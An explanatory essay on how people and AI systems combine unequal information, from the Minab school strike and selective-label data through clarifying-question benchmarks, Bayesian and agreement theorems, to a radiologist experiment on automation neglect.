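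Before the war, US Central Command, which ran the attack, loaded the site under its old classification into the Maven Smart System. This software, made by Palantir, merges more than 150 data inputs into one picture for commanders. Military Times reports that it also uses Claude, Anthropic's language model, to rank targets. Staff had once spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets, but Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. The school was among the recommended targets for the first day, when US forces hit more than 1,000 targets.

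People did review it, and the usual process involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. The New Indian Express, summarizing Bloomberg, reports that confidence in the classification stayed high throughout. Multiple reviews give much less protection when they rely on the same source. If five reviewers each catch 80% of errors independently, about one error in 3,000 gets past all of them. If all five take the classification from the same database entry, they may miss a wrong one every time.

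The officials said some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting faults in it, and that nothing showed its software had caused the mistake. If both accounts are right, some staff misjudged the software's function as well as its data, taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound when the software was not checking for this.

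However, the gap was partly visible. CNN reported in July that the targeting databases carried warnings that some records were out of date and needed review, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two of its sources said the commanders did this for "expediency". *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays CNN's explanation that analysts had updated mobile and more threatening sites first and left fixed ones for later. Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. A commander can see from a warning about age that an entry might be wrong, but when so many entries are old, the warning gives little help in finding the one that is now a school. The analyst's note could have identified that entry, or at least shown somebody where to look.

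Former military officials told the news site Semafor that "humans — not AI" were to blame, because people had maintained the stale data that went into Maven. They seem to be right about the origin of the error, since no published account describes a model misidentifying the school as a base from imagery. But the officials who described the inquiry also listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with the rush and the cuts to civilian protection staff. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site. A person's wrong entry can do more damage when software moves it from the database to a target list in minutes. It is unknown whether reviewers with more time would have caught this one.

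Palantir has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. They should help with contradictions among the records Maven can read, but they couldn't find a note like the one from 2019 unless somebody also connected Maven to the system that holds it.

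The death toll is disputed. Bloomberg reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children, and Amnesty International reports 156, including 120 children. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), Iranian authorities told the *New York Times* that at least 175 people died. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, but Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, gives 168 as the total. In March, Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* quoted a journalist who said that nobody outside the Iranian government had confirmed its count.

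The Pentagon has not published its findings. In March it appointed a general from outside Central Command to investigate, who submitted a report in April, according to Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*. In the autumn, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials planned to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest, and that both houses of Congress had draft provisions to force its release. It was still unpublished in late November, according to Wattan News Agency's *أسرار حرب إيران.. ماذا يخفي البنتاغون عن العالم؟*, an Arabic summary of an article in *The Atlantic*. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN fact-finding mission has published its own conclusion that there are reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The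 details of the analyst's note, the warnings and the staff's expectations still depend on anonymous sources.

### When the data hide a cause

The record at Minab was wrong, but even a correct record can mislead a model if the record leaves out the reason for what it shows.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers in the 1990s trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One model learned rules that people could read, including the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Doctors knew this was wrong as medical advice, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals had usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked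 so well that they were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients.

Suppose 15% of asthma patients would die if hospitals sent them home, 5% die in intensive care, and 10% of other patients die under ordinary care. The records contain the 5% and the 10%. They don't contain the 15%, because hospitals did not send these patients home. A model trained on the records correctly estimates the risk of death under the care that hospitals already gave:

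P(death | record, usual care)

To decide whom to send home, a hospital needs to know:

P(death | record, sent home)

The two can differ most for exactly the patients whom doctors worried about most, since those patients got the most treatment.

Testing the model on more patients would not have exposed the problem. The test patients came from the same hospitals and received the same intensive care, so the asthma rule would have made the predictions more accurate. In the original study, a neural network had the best AUC at 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The researchers decided against using the network on patients because it had probably learned the asthma pattern too, and nobody could read the network to tell what else it had learned.

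Caruana and colleagues later built readable models from data on about 14,000 pneumonia patients, and these were nearly as accurate as the best methods. The asthma pattern appeared again, but this time an expert could find it and correct it by hand. The expert still has to recognize that the pattern is wrong. That is easy here for anyone who knows how hospitals treat asthma, but a pattern that comes from a less familiar practice might be mistaken for a discovery.

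The pneumonia data at least had an outcome for every patient. In many other settings, people's earlier decisions determine which outcomes can be observed. A bank finds out whether someone repays a loan only if it lends them the money, and a court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the recorded outcome a model learns from.

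When judges act on facts that nobody wrote down, a model trained on the defendants they released can underestimate the risk of releasing everyone. Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical files. The judges jail 400 of them because of something they notice in court and release the other 600, of whom 60 fail to return. A model trained on the released group predicts that 10% of people with this file will fail to return. If 40% of the jailed defendants would also have failed to return, the true rate for the whole group is 22%, and a court that relied on the model and released everyone would have 220 absences instead of the 100 it expected. But if the judges' impressions were worthless and the jailed defendants would have behaved like the others, 10% is right, and the model's data would be the same in either case.

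*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes a partial solution that relies on some judges being more lenient than others. If courts assign cases more or less at random, each judge sees a similar mix of people. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90% of defendants and a strict one releases 80%. The researchers start with the people the lenient judge released, whose outcomes they know, and remove those the model rates riskiest until 80% of the judge's original group remains. They can then compare how many of the remaining people failed to return with the number for the strict judge. The method needs enough lenient judges, and it gives no information about defendants whom even the most lenient judge would jail.

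Using this kind of comparison, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) estimated in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* that an algorithm could have prevented up to 24.7% of crime by defendants awaiting trial in New York City without jailing more people. They also found signs that judges often made worse decisions because of things they noticed that were not in the file. Information that only the person has may therefore be useless, or harmful if the person gives it too much weight.

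### Requests that leave something out

Someone on blood thinners asks a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen for a headache, but doesn't mention the blood thinners. Unlike the pneumonia model, a language model can respond with a question about missing information, and researchers have tested whether language models do so.

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gave models reasoning problems with exactly one necessary fact removed and asked them to choose, from a list, the question that would supply it. The best models did well on school mathematics but were right only 40–50% of the time on logic and planning problems. They often failed even when they could solve the complete version, so noticing what a problem lacks is apparently a different skill from solving it. On the planning problems, models also tended to avoid answering "not sure" when they had that option.

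*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models decline to answer when a question has no proper answer, for example because the user has left out essential details or assumed something false. It covered 20 models and 20 datasets. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning, which improves results on mathematics and programming, made models 24% worse on average at declining to answer.

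People often give details bit by bit in conversation. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) imitated this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting complete instructions into pieces and revealing one piece per turn. Average performance across six tasks was 39% lower than when the models received the full instructions at once. The models tended to fill the gaps with assumptions, attempt a full answer too early and then stick to it when the missing details arrived.

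The harm from not asking is easiest to see in programming, where a test can show whether the result works. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2026) removed details from real software problems and let models question a simulated user who knew the missing details. When models did ask, they got useful information, and their performance rose by up to 74% compared with working without it. But they were bad at telling vague requests from complete ones, so they were also bad at deciding when to ask.

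*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) studied omissions that users made themselves, rather than gaps that researchers created on purpose. The experiment involved 1,298 people in Britain. The language models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given a full description of a medical case. When members of the public read the same cases and consulted the same models, they identified one less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people without a model. This was partly because users often gave the model only part of the description, and partly because they failed to pick out correct suggestions from its replies.

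Zhang, Knox and Choi (2025), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggest that models answer without asking for missing context partly because of how they are trained. Raters compare single replies, and a complete answer looks better than a question, even if it answers something the user did not mean. When raters instead judged each reply by where it led after another turn, models learned to ask more usefully, though the improvement was modest.

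Most of these results come from 2024 and 2025 models that the companies have since replaced, so the exact figures probably don't describe current systems. A good assistant would interrupt with a question only when the possible answers would lead to different advice and the wrong advice would be harmful. If someone asks about taking ibuprofen, for example, it would ask whether they take blood thinners, but not which brand of ibuprofen they have.

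### When context is worth more than extra data

A person who can find out what is special about a case can have an advantage over an algorithm with a fixed list of inputs. *The Value of Context* (2024), by the economists Andrei Iakovlev and Annie Liang, finds that this advantage is often smaller than these gaps suggest.

In Iakovlev and Liang's model, a person such as a patient chooses between an algorithm and a human evaluator. The algorithm uses the same long list of facts for everyone. The human considers fewer facts but can choose them to suit the individual, as a doctor does when one answer prompts the next question. The value of context is what the patient gains from this tailoring, compared with an evaluator who sees the same number of standard facts. Iakovlev and Liang assume that a very large number of facts could matter and that the patient does not know in detail how they relate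 to one another and to the outcome. Their main result is that, under these conditions, the benefit of the algorithm's additional facts generally outweighs the value of context.

As an extreme example, suppose there are 100 yes-or-no facts about a patient, and a coin toss decides whether each of the 2^100 possible combinations leads to a good or a bad outcome. If a doctor asks about 30 of the facts, 2^70 combinations still fit the answers, and very nearly half of them lead to a bad outcome. There are about 3 × 10^25 ways to choose the 30 questions, but even the best choice would move the estimated chance of a bad outcome away from 50% by less than a billionth. Tailoring the questions doesn't help here because each fact matters only in combination with all the others.

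The result in this example also depends heavily on the assumptions. If each fact added or subtracted its own amount of risk, a doctor who asked about the 30 facts with the largest effects would learn far more than one who asked about 30 at random. In the coin-toss case, a longer list would not help the algorithm much either, unless it were almost complete. Medicine is presumably somewhere in between, with a few facts that matter a great deal by themselves and many that matter in combination.

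The result therefore does not cover cases where people already know which fact is decisive. A patient with a penicillin allergy can know that the doctor should hear about it without a theory of how a hundred facts interact. Likewise, everyone involved in choosing targets knew that it mattered whether a building was a school, and Maven's 150 data inputs could not make up for getting that wrong. Counting facts also does not account for errors in them. A longer list helps less if some entries are ten years old, or if the outcomes come only from people a judge chose to release.

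Iakovlev and Liang also compare the two evaluators as though the patient had to choose between them. But a hospital can give the algorithm's score to the doctor, who then has to decide how much to adjust a risk estimate of 4.8% when the patient's face is grey.

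## The mathematics of combining unequal information

A doctor who receives a machine's risk estimate has to combine it with what they have seen themselves. Probability theory gives an exact way to do this, but the right answer depends on what information the machine used, which the doctor cannot tell from the estimate.

### A symptom and two coins

Suppose 20% of patients like the one a doctor is seeing have a disease, so the odds are 1 to 4. The doctor notices a symptom that is four times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. Multiplying the odds by this likelihood ratio of 4 gives 4 to 4, or a 50% chance of disease. A machine that started from the same 20% and processed the patient's data also reports 50%.

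If the machine did not have the symptom, other evidence must have raised its estimate from 20% to 50%, so that evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4 as well. Suppose it is also independent of the symptom given the disease. This means that among people who have the disease, those with the symptom are no more likely than the others to show the machine's evidence, and that the same is true among people who do not have it. The doctor can then multiply the odds by both ratios:

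1/4 × 4 × 4 = 4

The odds are now 4 to 1, an 80% chance of disease.

If the machine did use the symptom, its 50% estimate already accounts for it. The doctor has nothing to add, so the right answer is 50%. A doctor who treats whenever the chance is above 60% should treat in the first case but not in the second, although the symptom and the number on the screen are the same in both. The decision depends on whether the symptom is shared information (X_M ∩ X_H) or human-only information (X_H \ X_M).

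Many real cases fall between the two. The machine may not receive the symptom as an input but may receive a blood test result that rises for the same reason the symptom appears. Multiplying both ratios would count some of the evidence twice, and the right answer would usually be between 50% and 80%. A list of the machine's inputs would help the doctor, but they would also need to know how strongly the test result and the symptom are correlated.

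In the disease example, the machine's number conveys its evidence to a doctor who knows how to read it. Sometimes the number conveys nothing. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, and the outcome is 1 if exactly one lands heads and 0 otherwise. The machine sees one coin and the person sees the other. Whichever way its coin fell, the machine reports a 50% chance that the outcome is 1, because the other coin is equally likely to be heads or tails. The person reports 50% for the same reason. The two coins together determine the outcome, but however often the machine and the person exchange these estimates, neither learns how the other's coin fell.

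*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) uses this example to distinguish two kinds of information. Two signals are substitutes if each is worth less to someone who already has the other, like two thermometers in the same room, and complements if each is worth more. The coins are an extreme case of complements, as are the 100 interacting yes-or-no facts that illustrated Iakovlev and Liang's result on the value of context.

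### The value of information

To say how much a signal is worth, one has to specify a decision and what is at stake in it. The value of a signal V is the average payoff of someone who uses it as well as possible, minus the average payoff of someone who makes the best choice without it:

value of V = R(V) − R(nothing)

Suppose treating a sick patient gains 2 units of health, treating a healthy one loses 3, and leaving a patient alone counts as zero. The threshold for treatment is then a 60% chance of disease, where the expected gain and loss are equal (2 × 0.6 = 3 × 0.4). Suppose also that the doctor has seen the symptom and the machine's estimate of 50%, and thinks it equally likely that the machine used the symptom or didn't. The chance of disease is 50% if it did and 80% if it didn't, which averages to 65%, so the doctor treats, for an average gain of 0.25 units.

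If the doctor could look up the machine's inputs first, they would treat at 80%, for an average gain of 1, and hold back at 50%, for a gain of zero, which averages 0.5. Finding out whether the machine used the symptom therefore adds 0.25 units per patient, doubling the average gain. But if the threshold were 40%, the doctor would treat either way, and finding out would add nothing. A signal that greatly changes a person's beliefs still has no value if it never changes what they do.

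The value of two signals together can differ from the sum of their separate values. If someone wins 1 unit for correctly guessing whether two fair coins match, seeing one coin is worth nothing, because they will still be right only half the time. Seeing both is worth half a unit on average, because they will always be right. A designer who tested each input by itself would discard both.

### How much one side could add to the other

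Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, turned this definition into a measure of how much one side could improve the other's decisions. They start with decisions that a person has already made, D, and a further signal V, such as the machine's predictions. The added value of the signal is:

R(D and V) − R(D)

R is again the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker, who knows how the signals relate to the outcomes and uses the signals perfectly. To estimate the added value from past cases, the researchers train one program to predict the outcome from the person's decisions alone, and another to predict it from the decisions and the signal. They then compare the payoffs of choices based on each program's predictions. A small difference means either that the signal is irrelevant to the decision or that the person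 already uses equivalent information. The same calculation can measure how much the person's judgement, as V, adds to the machine's predictions, as D.

Guo and colleagues applied this to deepfake detection, where people or a model judge whether a video is genuine. They used judgements that another team had collected from 5,524 people. Their upper limit was the value of all the recorded information: the model's predictions, the people's judgements, and seven features of each video, such as how blurry it was and whether a face flickered. The model's predictions contained about 65% of that value, and the judgements people made alone contained about 15%. When people could see the model's predictions, their final decisions contained only about 30%, less than half as much as the predictions themselves.

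This result shows how much value people lost but not why. They may have distrusted the model or not known which of its predictions to follow. The features give some idea of what people and the model each overlooked. Information about whether a face flickered would have added more to people's judgements than to the model's, so people seem to have made less use of it. Information about whether the video showed someone with dark skin would have added more to the model's predictions.

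In an application to chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues compared five image models with radiologists' written reports, using later blood tests as the outcome. In all five comparisons, the model and the reports each added value to the other.

They also tested whether the measure predicts which model will help people most. In an online experiment, 421 people estimated the prices of 12 houses, then revised their estimates after seeing a model's. The two models were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. One used only four features that people could understand, such as the year of construction. The other also used two features that the researchers had made meaningless to people by relabelling them "Feature X" and "Feature Y". The second model reduced people's average error by 6.2 percentage points and the first by 6.0, with overlapping ranges of uncertainty. When the display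 highlighted the features that gave the model something to add, the reductions were 6.9 and 5.3 points. The researchers call the experiment a proof of concept because they built the advantage into it.

The measure can miss machine information that is useful only in combination with what the person knows. It uses a person's decisions to represent their information, on the assumption that any information they use will change what they decide. But someone who knows only one coin answers 50% whichever way it fell, so the measure would give the machine's coin an added value of zero, even though the two coins together give the answer. Analysts would find the connection only if they had also recorded the person's coin, and human-only information often goes unrecorded.

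### Why no fixed rule is safe

Hospitals could avoid some of this loss by having a program, rather than the doctor, combine the two estimates. The program could average them or follow whichever side is more confident. This may not be safe even if both sides are calibrated, meaning, for example, that 80% of the patients to whom they give an 80% chance of disease have it. The table describes two invented hospitals with 100 patients each.

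| Doctor's estimate | Machine's estimate | Patients | Sick at hospital A | Sick at hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| 80% | 40% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 40% | 80% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 40% | 40% | 40 | 20 | 10 |

At both hospitals, the doctor and the machine are calibrated. If each classifies a patient as sick whenever their estimate is above 50%, each is right about 70 patients. Averaging the estimates gives 60% for the 20 patients on whom they disagree, so the program classifies those patients as sick. Following the more confident side has the same effect, since 80% is further from 50% than 40% is. At hospital B these rules are right about 80 patients. At hospital A they are right about only 60, fewer than the doctor or the machine alone. Hospital A would do better to classify a patient as healthy whenever the two disagree, but that rule would be right about only 60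 patients at hospital B. The estimates are identical at the two hospitals, so nobody could tell from them which rule to use.

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) studies fixed rules for turning both parties' calibrated estimates into a yes-or-no decision. It calls a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the least accurate party, and non-collaborative if it always follows the same party, with minor exceptions. It proves that every reliable rule is non-collaborative, so any rule that makes real use of both estimates will be less accurate than either party in some situations.

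One useful exception is that it is safe to follow a calibrated party who is completely certain, because no further information could change their answer. An estimate of 95% isn't enough, because estimates that are right 95% of the time overall may be right much less often when the other side disagrees. The exception suggests letting one side make the decisions and the other override only obvious mistakes. Someone who knew for certain that the building at Minab was a school could have overruled the target database without knowing anything about its other inputs.

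The theorem is about guarantees and does not show that combining estimates usually fails. Peng and colleagues identify two conditions under which combining can work. If the parties' errors are independent, a majority vote or an average can beat any single party. Otherwise, someone needs data on how the estimates and outcomes vary together, as in the table's last two columns.

The theorem also depends on counting right and wrong answers. If the hospital scores the estimates by squared error, which penalizes large errors most heavily, the average of two estimates never scores worse than the less accurate one. At hospital A, averaging slightly improves the score, from 0.200 to 0.192 (lower is better), but makes the yes-or-no decisions worse. Averaging is therefore safer for a hospital that wants a risk figure than for one that has to decide whom to treat.

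### When nobody knows how good the machine is

A hospital could use data on past cases to find out which column of the table it is in. But people often use a model on a new kind of task, for which no such data exist. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) asked what a perfectly rational person could do in that situation.

In their basic model, the person and the AI each forecast some quantity, and each forecast is a noisy measurement of the truth. The person knows how good their own forecasts are and how those forecasts relate to the AI's, but is unsure how closely the AI's forecasts follow the truth. This is realistic when forecasts are much easier to get than outcomes. For example, a scientist can ask a language model to predict the results of hundreds of experiments, but would have to run the experiments to check the predictions.

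The person wants a rule that makes some use of the AI and beats their own forecast for every level of AI quality they consider possible. If they knew exactly how good the AI was, they could benefit from almost any new information in its forecasts. If they don't know, it matters whether they and the AI tend to be wrong in the same direction. Such a rule exists if their errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated and the person is sure that the AI's forecasts follow the truth at least a little. The person works out what they would expect the AI to forecast, given their own forecast, and then adjusts their own forecast by a small, fixed fraction of the difference between the AI's actual forecast and the expected one.

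When the errors may be positively correlated, a rule of this kind exists only if:

γ < δ × (the share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is error)

Here γ is the largest covariance between the person's errors and the AI's that the person considers possible, and δ is the smallest covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth. Covariance measures how strongly two quantities rise and fall together. If half the variation in the person's forecasts is error, δ has to be more than twice γ for the person to be sure that the AI will help. If only a fifth is error, δ has to be more than five times γ, so better forecasters need a much stronger AI.

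The disease example shows how such correlation arises. If the doctor and the machine both relied on the symptom and it was misleading, both estimates would be too high. The more information they share, the more their errors tend to coincide, and the less the doctor can conclude from their agreement.

Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation between human and AI errors with GPT-5 and a smaller version of it. On ForecastBench, a collection of forecasting questions with 7,383 human forecasts, the correlation was 0.96, where 1 is perfect. On predictions of the results of 43 social-science survey experiments, it was 0.22. They also tried instructions meant to make the model's errors less like people's, such as telling it to reason as a contrarian or to correct the errors people were likely to make. Of the 12 combinations of instruction and task, only the contrarian instruction on the survey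 experiments made the correlation negative. In that case, combining the human and AI forecasts reduced squared error by about 6% compared with the best use of the human forecasts alone.

The 0.96 correlation probably overstates how alike people and models are. If something happens that nobody could have foreseen, everyone's forecast is too low, and this alone makes their errors correlate. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any knowledge. The raw human forecasts also had a squared error of 0.514. On yes-or-no questions scored as 0 or 1, always answering 50% would give 0.25, so either these forecasts were surprisingly bad or the way they were matched to outcomes needs explaining. The survey's modest correlation is easier to interpret.

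Failing the condition rules out only a guarantee that holds across every possibility the person considers. Many people would reasonably use an AI without that guarantee if it will probably help them.

### Learning to work together by trial and error

A doctor and a machine that see thousands of patients could learn from the results how to work together. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity*, studied how long this would take. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, a player learns which option gives the best results by trying them, and sees only the result of the option they chose.

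In each round of their model:

1. The machine receives information that the person cannot see.
2. It sends the person a recommendation, which can be a suggested action, a risk score, a highlighted image or anything else.
3. The person combines this with their own private information and acts.
4. Both sides observe the action and how well it turned out.

Each side has a set of policies. A machine policy turns the machine's information into a recommendation, and a human policy turns that recommendation and the person's own information into an action. The goal is to find the pair of policies that works best together. Regret is the total payoff lost by not using that pair from the start. The model also includes what Bordt and von Luxburg call opacity: neither side has access to the other's policies, so the machine cannot determine what the doctor would have done after a different recommendation.

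Write T for the number of rounds, K for the number of actions, and N₁ and N₂ for the numbers of machine and human policies. Without private information or opacity, the two sides can keep their expected regret down to:

√(2TK ln(N₁N₂))

With either one, there are problems on which they cannot do better than a constant times:

√(TN₁)

This is true even when there are only two actions and the person follows a single fixed policy. If the person's policy is fixed and the number of machine policies rises from 100 to 10,000, the first bound increases by about 41%, while the second increases tenfold.

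The reason is that a well-informed pair can learn about many policies from one result. Suppose a doctor treats a patient and the patient recovers. If the machine could determine that 400 of its policies would also have led the doctor to treat, it could give all 400 some credit. With private information or opacity, it cannot determine this, so in the worst case it has to try its policies one by one.

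The coins show why the two sides also have to coordinate. The machine could always report 50%, or it could show a red light for heads and a green one for tails. The light is better only if the person has learned what the colours mean and combines them with their own coin. Until then, using the light doesn't improve the result, and the person has no reason to learn the code while the machine isn't using it.

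Bordt and von Luxburg describe two ways to make learning easier. The person can tell the machine which policy to use in each round, which brings the regret close to the best possible. Their algorithm for this resembles how developers already build a few candidate models from old data and test which one works best with doctors. The other way is to ensure that the better machine policy is the same whatever the person does. A fixed rule that assigns each case to either the doctor or the machine achieves this. The two sides can then keep their regret below a limit that depends on the numbers of policies only through a logarithm, as in the first formula. But the rule makes learning easier by stopping the doctor from combining the symptom with the machine's estimate for the same patient.

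These are worst-case results about two perfectly rational players with unlimited computing power, and they do not show that a typical medical problem is as hard as the worst one. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that people could not perform the calculations in their algorithms, and that hospitals often cannot experiment on patients in this way. They also suspect, but have not proved, that the hard cases include the common arrangement in which a machine makes yes-or-no recommendations and a person learns when to override them.

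### Agreement by exchanging predictions

So far, the machine has given its estimate once, but two doctors who disagreed about a patient would talk, and each might change their mind several times. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) gives a theorem about where such a conversation can end. Suppose two people have the same prior, meaning that before seeing any evidence they would have assigned the same probabilities to everything that might happen and everything either might observe. Suppose also that their current estimates are common knowledge, so that each knows the other's, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. Then their estimates must be equal, even if they are based on quite different information.

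In the disease example, the doctor and the machine both announce 50%. If their evidence is independent given the disease under their shared prior, each can infer from the other's number that the other's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4, and both move to 80%. If the prior instead specifies that the machine also has the symptom as an input and that the doctor has no other evidence, both stay at 50%. The same two announcements lead to different conclusions because a shared prior includes what each side could have observed. The theorem therefore assumes that the doctor already knows what the machine could have observed, which is what the doctor most needed to find out.

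Aaronson later proved, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, that two such reasoners can very probably bring their estimates within ε of each other by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits, regardless of how much either of them knows. But they still need a common prior, which a doctor and a neural network do not have.

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the common prior with a condition that the two sides can learn to meet. The model makes a prediction, the person replies with theirs, the model revises, and they continue until the predictions are close. Both then learn the true outcome and go on to the next case. The condition, called conversation calibration, is that each side's predictions match the outcomes on average, even among the cases where the other side had just given a particular answer. For example, if a doctor puts the chance of illness at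 80% and the model replies with 30%, then 30% of such patients should be sick.

At the invented hospital A, a machine that met this condition would have learned how to interpret a disagreement with the doctor. When the doctor says 80% and the machine's evidence points to 40%, the machine outputs 0%, because none of the ten such patients in the records was sick. At hospital B, it outputs 100% for the same two estimates. This doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorem, because the machine uses the outcomes from past pairs of estimates, which a fixed rule does not have.

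Collina and colleagues show that if both sides are calibrated in this way over enough cases, they will come within ε of each other in all but a fraction δ of cases after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds. Their final predictions will also be more accurate than those either side started with. Getting within 10 percentage points on 90% of patients would take at most 1,000 rounds. If the two sides exchange recommended actions instead of percentages, and ε measures how much worse each thinks the other's action is, the limit is about 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds for the same values of ε and δ. Actual conversations may be much shorter, but a guarantee of this length is of little use to a busy doctor.

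The assumptions about people are also demanding. The researchers can convert any model into one that meets the condition, but there is no way to do the same for the doctor, and the evidence that people count shared information twice suggests that many people would not meet it. Both sides also need to learn the outcome of every case, which courts and banks often cannot do for the people they turn down.

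The coin example is consistent with these theorems. The two rational parties remain ignorant after exchanging predictions, but they agree from the start, on 50%. Aumann's theorem guarantees that their estimates will be equal, not that they will be as good as the parties' combined information allows. Frongillo and colleagues proved that agreement implies accuracy when the two sides' signals are substitutes, in a strict sense that must hold at every stage of the conversation. The coin signals are complements, so this result does not apply.

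Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) showed in *Collaborative Prediction* that a weaker condition is enough. The condition is that whenever some model in a chosen class could beat a constant guess using both sides' information, at least one side can do slightly better than a constant guess alone. The two sides can then match the best model in that class by exchanging only predictions, not data. *Optimal Networks for Agentic Information Aggregation*, a 2026 paper that builds on this work, likewise describes the guarantee as relative to a restricted class of rules.

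That restriction reconciles the theorem with the coins. The condition holds for linear models, which add up a separate contribution from each fact, so the two sides are guaranteed to do at least as well as the best linear model of their combined information. But the effect of one coin depends entirely on the other, so the best linear model of the two coins is a constant 50%, which the parties already match with their first estimates. A model that could represent the interaction would predict perfectly, but the condition fails for such models because neither side can improve on 50% alone. More rounds would not help, but the person would have the answer at once if the machine displayed how its coin had landed.

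## How people combine a machine's output with what they know

Doctors can do worse with a machine's prediction than without it. A perfectly rational doctor would do no worse on average, because they would give the prediction the weight it deserves, even if that was none. Researchers have studied why this happens by giving people facts that a machine lacked and recording how they used those facts and the machine's prediction. They have also examined the decisions of call workers and judges who use risk scores at work.

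### Radiologists, X-rays and clinical histories

The most detailed experiment on this question is by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 227 professional radiologists, most of them through companies that read X-rays remotely for American hospitals, and used 324 past cases from Stanford's health system. The radiologists always saw a patient's chest X-ray. In some conditions they also saw an AI's prediction, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, CheXpert, had learned from about 224,000 X-rays and never received the history, so only the radiologists could use it.

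A patient's medical history can change what an X-ray means. A cloudy patch on the lung might be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has a persistent cough, the patch is probably pus from pneumonia, but without a cough, cancer becomes more likely.

Most of the radiologists saw each patient only once. Another 33, from a Vietnamese hospital group, read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. A further 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. The researchers could see from these repeated readings how the AI's prediction changed one radiologist's opinion of one patient.

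Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the judgments of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answers. A condition counted as present if the panel's average estimate was above 50%. The panel had also read the histories, which may make the histories look more useful than they are. If a doctor's note misled everyone in the same direction, radiologists who saw it would agree more with the panel without being more accurate. The results held up under several alternative standards, though these also relied on radiologists' opinions.

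The AI alone, with an AUC of 0.85, agreed with the panel better than 78% of the radiologists did. Access to the history brought radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the panel's answers. Access to the AI's predictions made no significant difference on average, whether or not the radiologists also had the history. The predictions still affected their work. When radiologists had them, their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's, and they spent about 4% longer on each case.

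This average combines gains and losses of similar size. The AI helped radiologists when it was confident that a condition was absent and made them worse when its prediction was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure on their own, but hurt the performance of those who had been confident that a condition was absent.

### Too little weight, and evidence counted twice

To find out what the radiologists were doing wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted their estimates to an equation:

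log(final odds) = d × log(own odds) + b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction)

The radiologist's own odds come from their reading without the AI. For a rational radiologist, b and d are both 1, and the likelihood ratio accounts for what they have already seen, so evidence they share with the AI counts only once. The version that best matched the radiologists' behaviour had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, and its likelihood ratio treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading.

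The radiologists therefore gave the AI too little weight compared with their own opinion, an error the researchers call automation neglect. They also mistakenly ignored the overlap between the two. With these weights, the doctor in the disease example would settle on about 59% whether or not the machine had used the symptom, when the right answers are 80% and 50%.

Giving the AI's predictions too little weight can't explain why the AI sometimes did harm. A radiologist who makes only that mistake still gains something, because they move in the right direction but not far enough. Ignoring the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own is worse because it can move them in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist notices a shadow on an X-ray and estimates a 40% chance, and the AI estimates 30% from the same shadow. Since the AI's estimate is lower and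 based on the same evidence, the radiologist should probably lower theirs. But 30% is three times the usual rate, so a radiologist who treats the prediction as new evidence will raise their estimate, to about 50% with the equation's weights.

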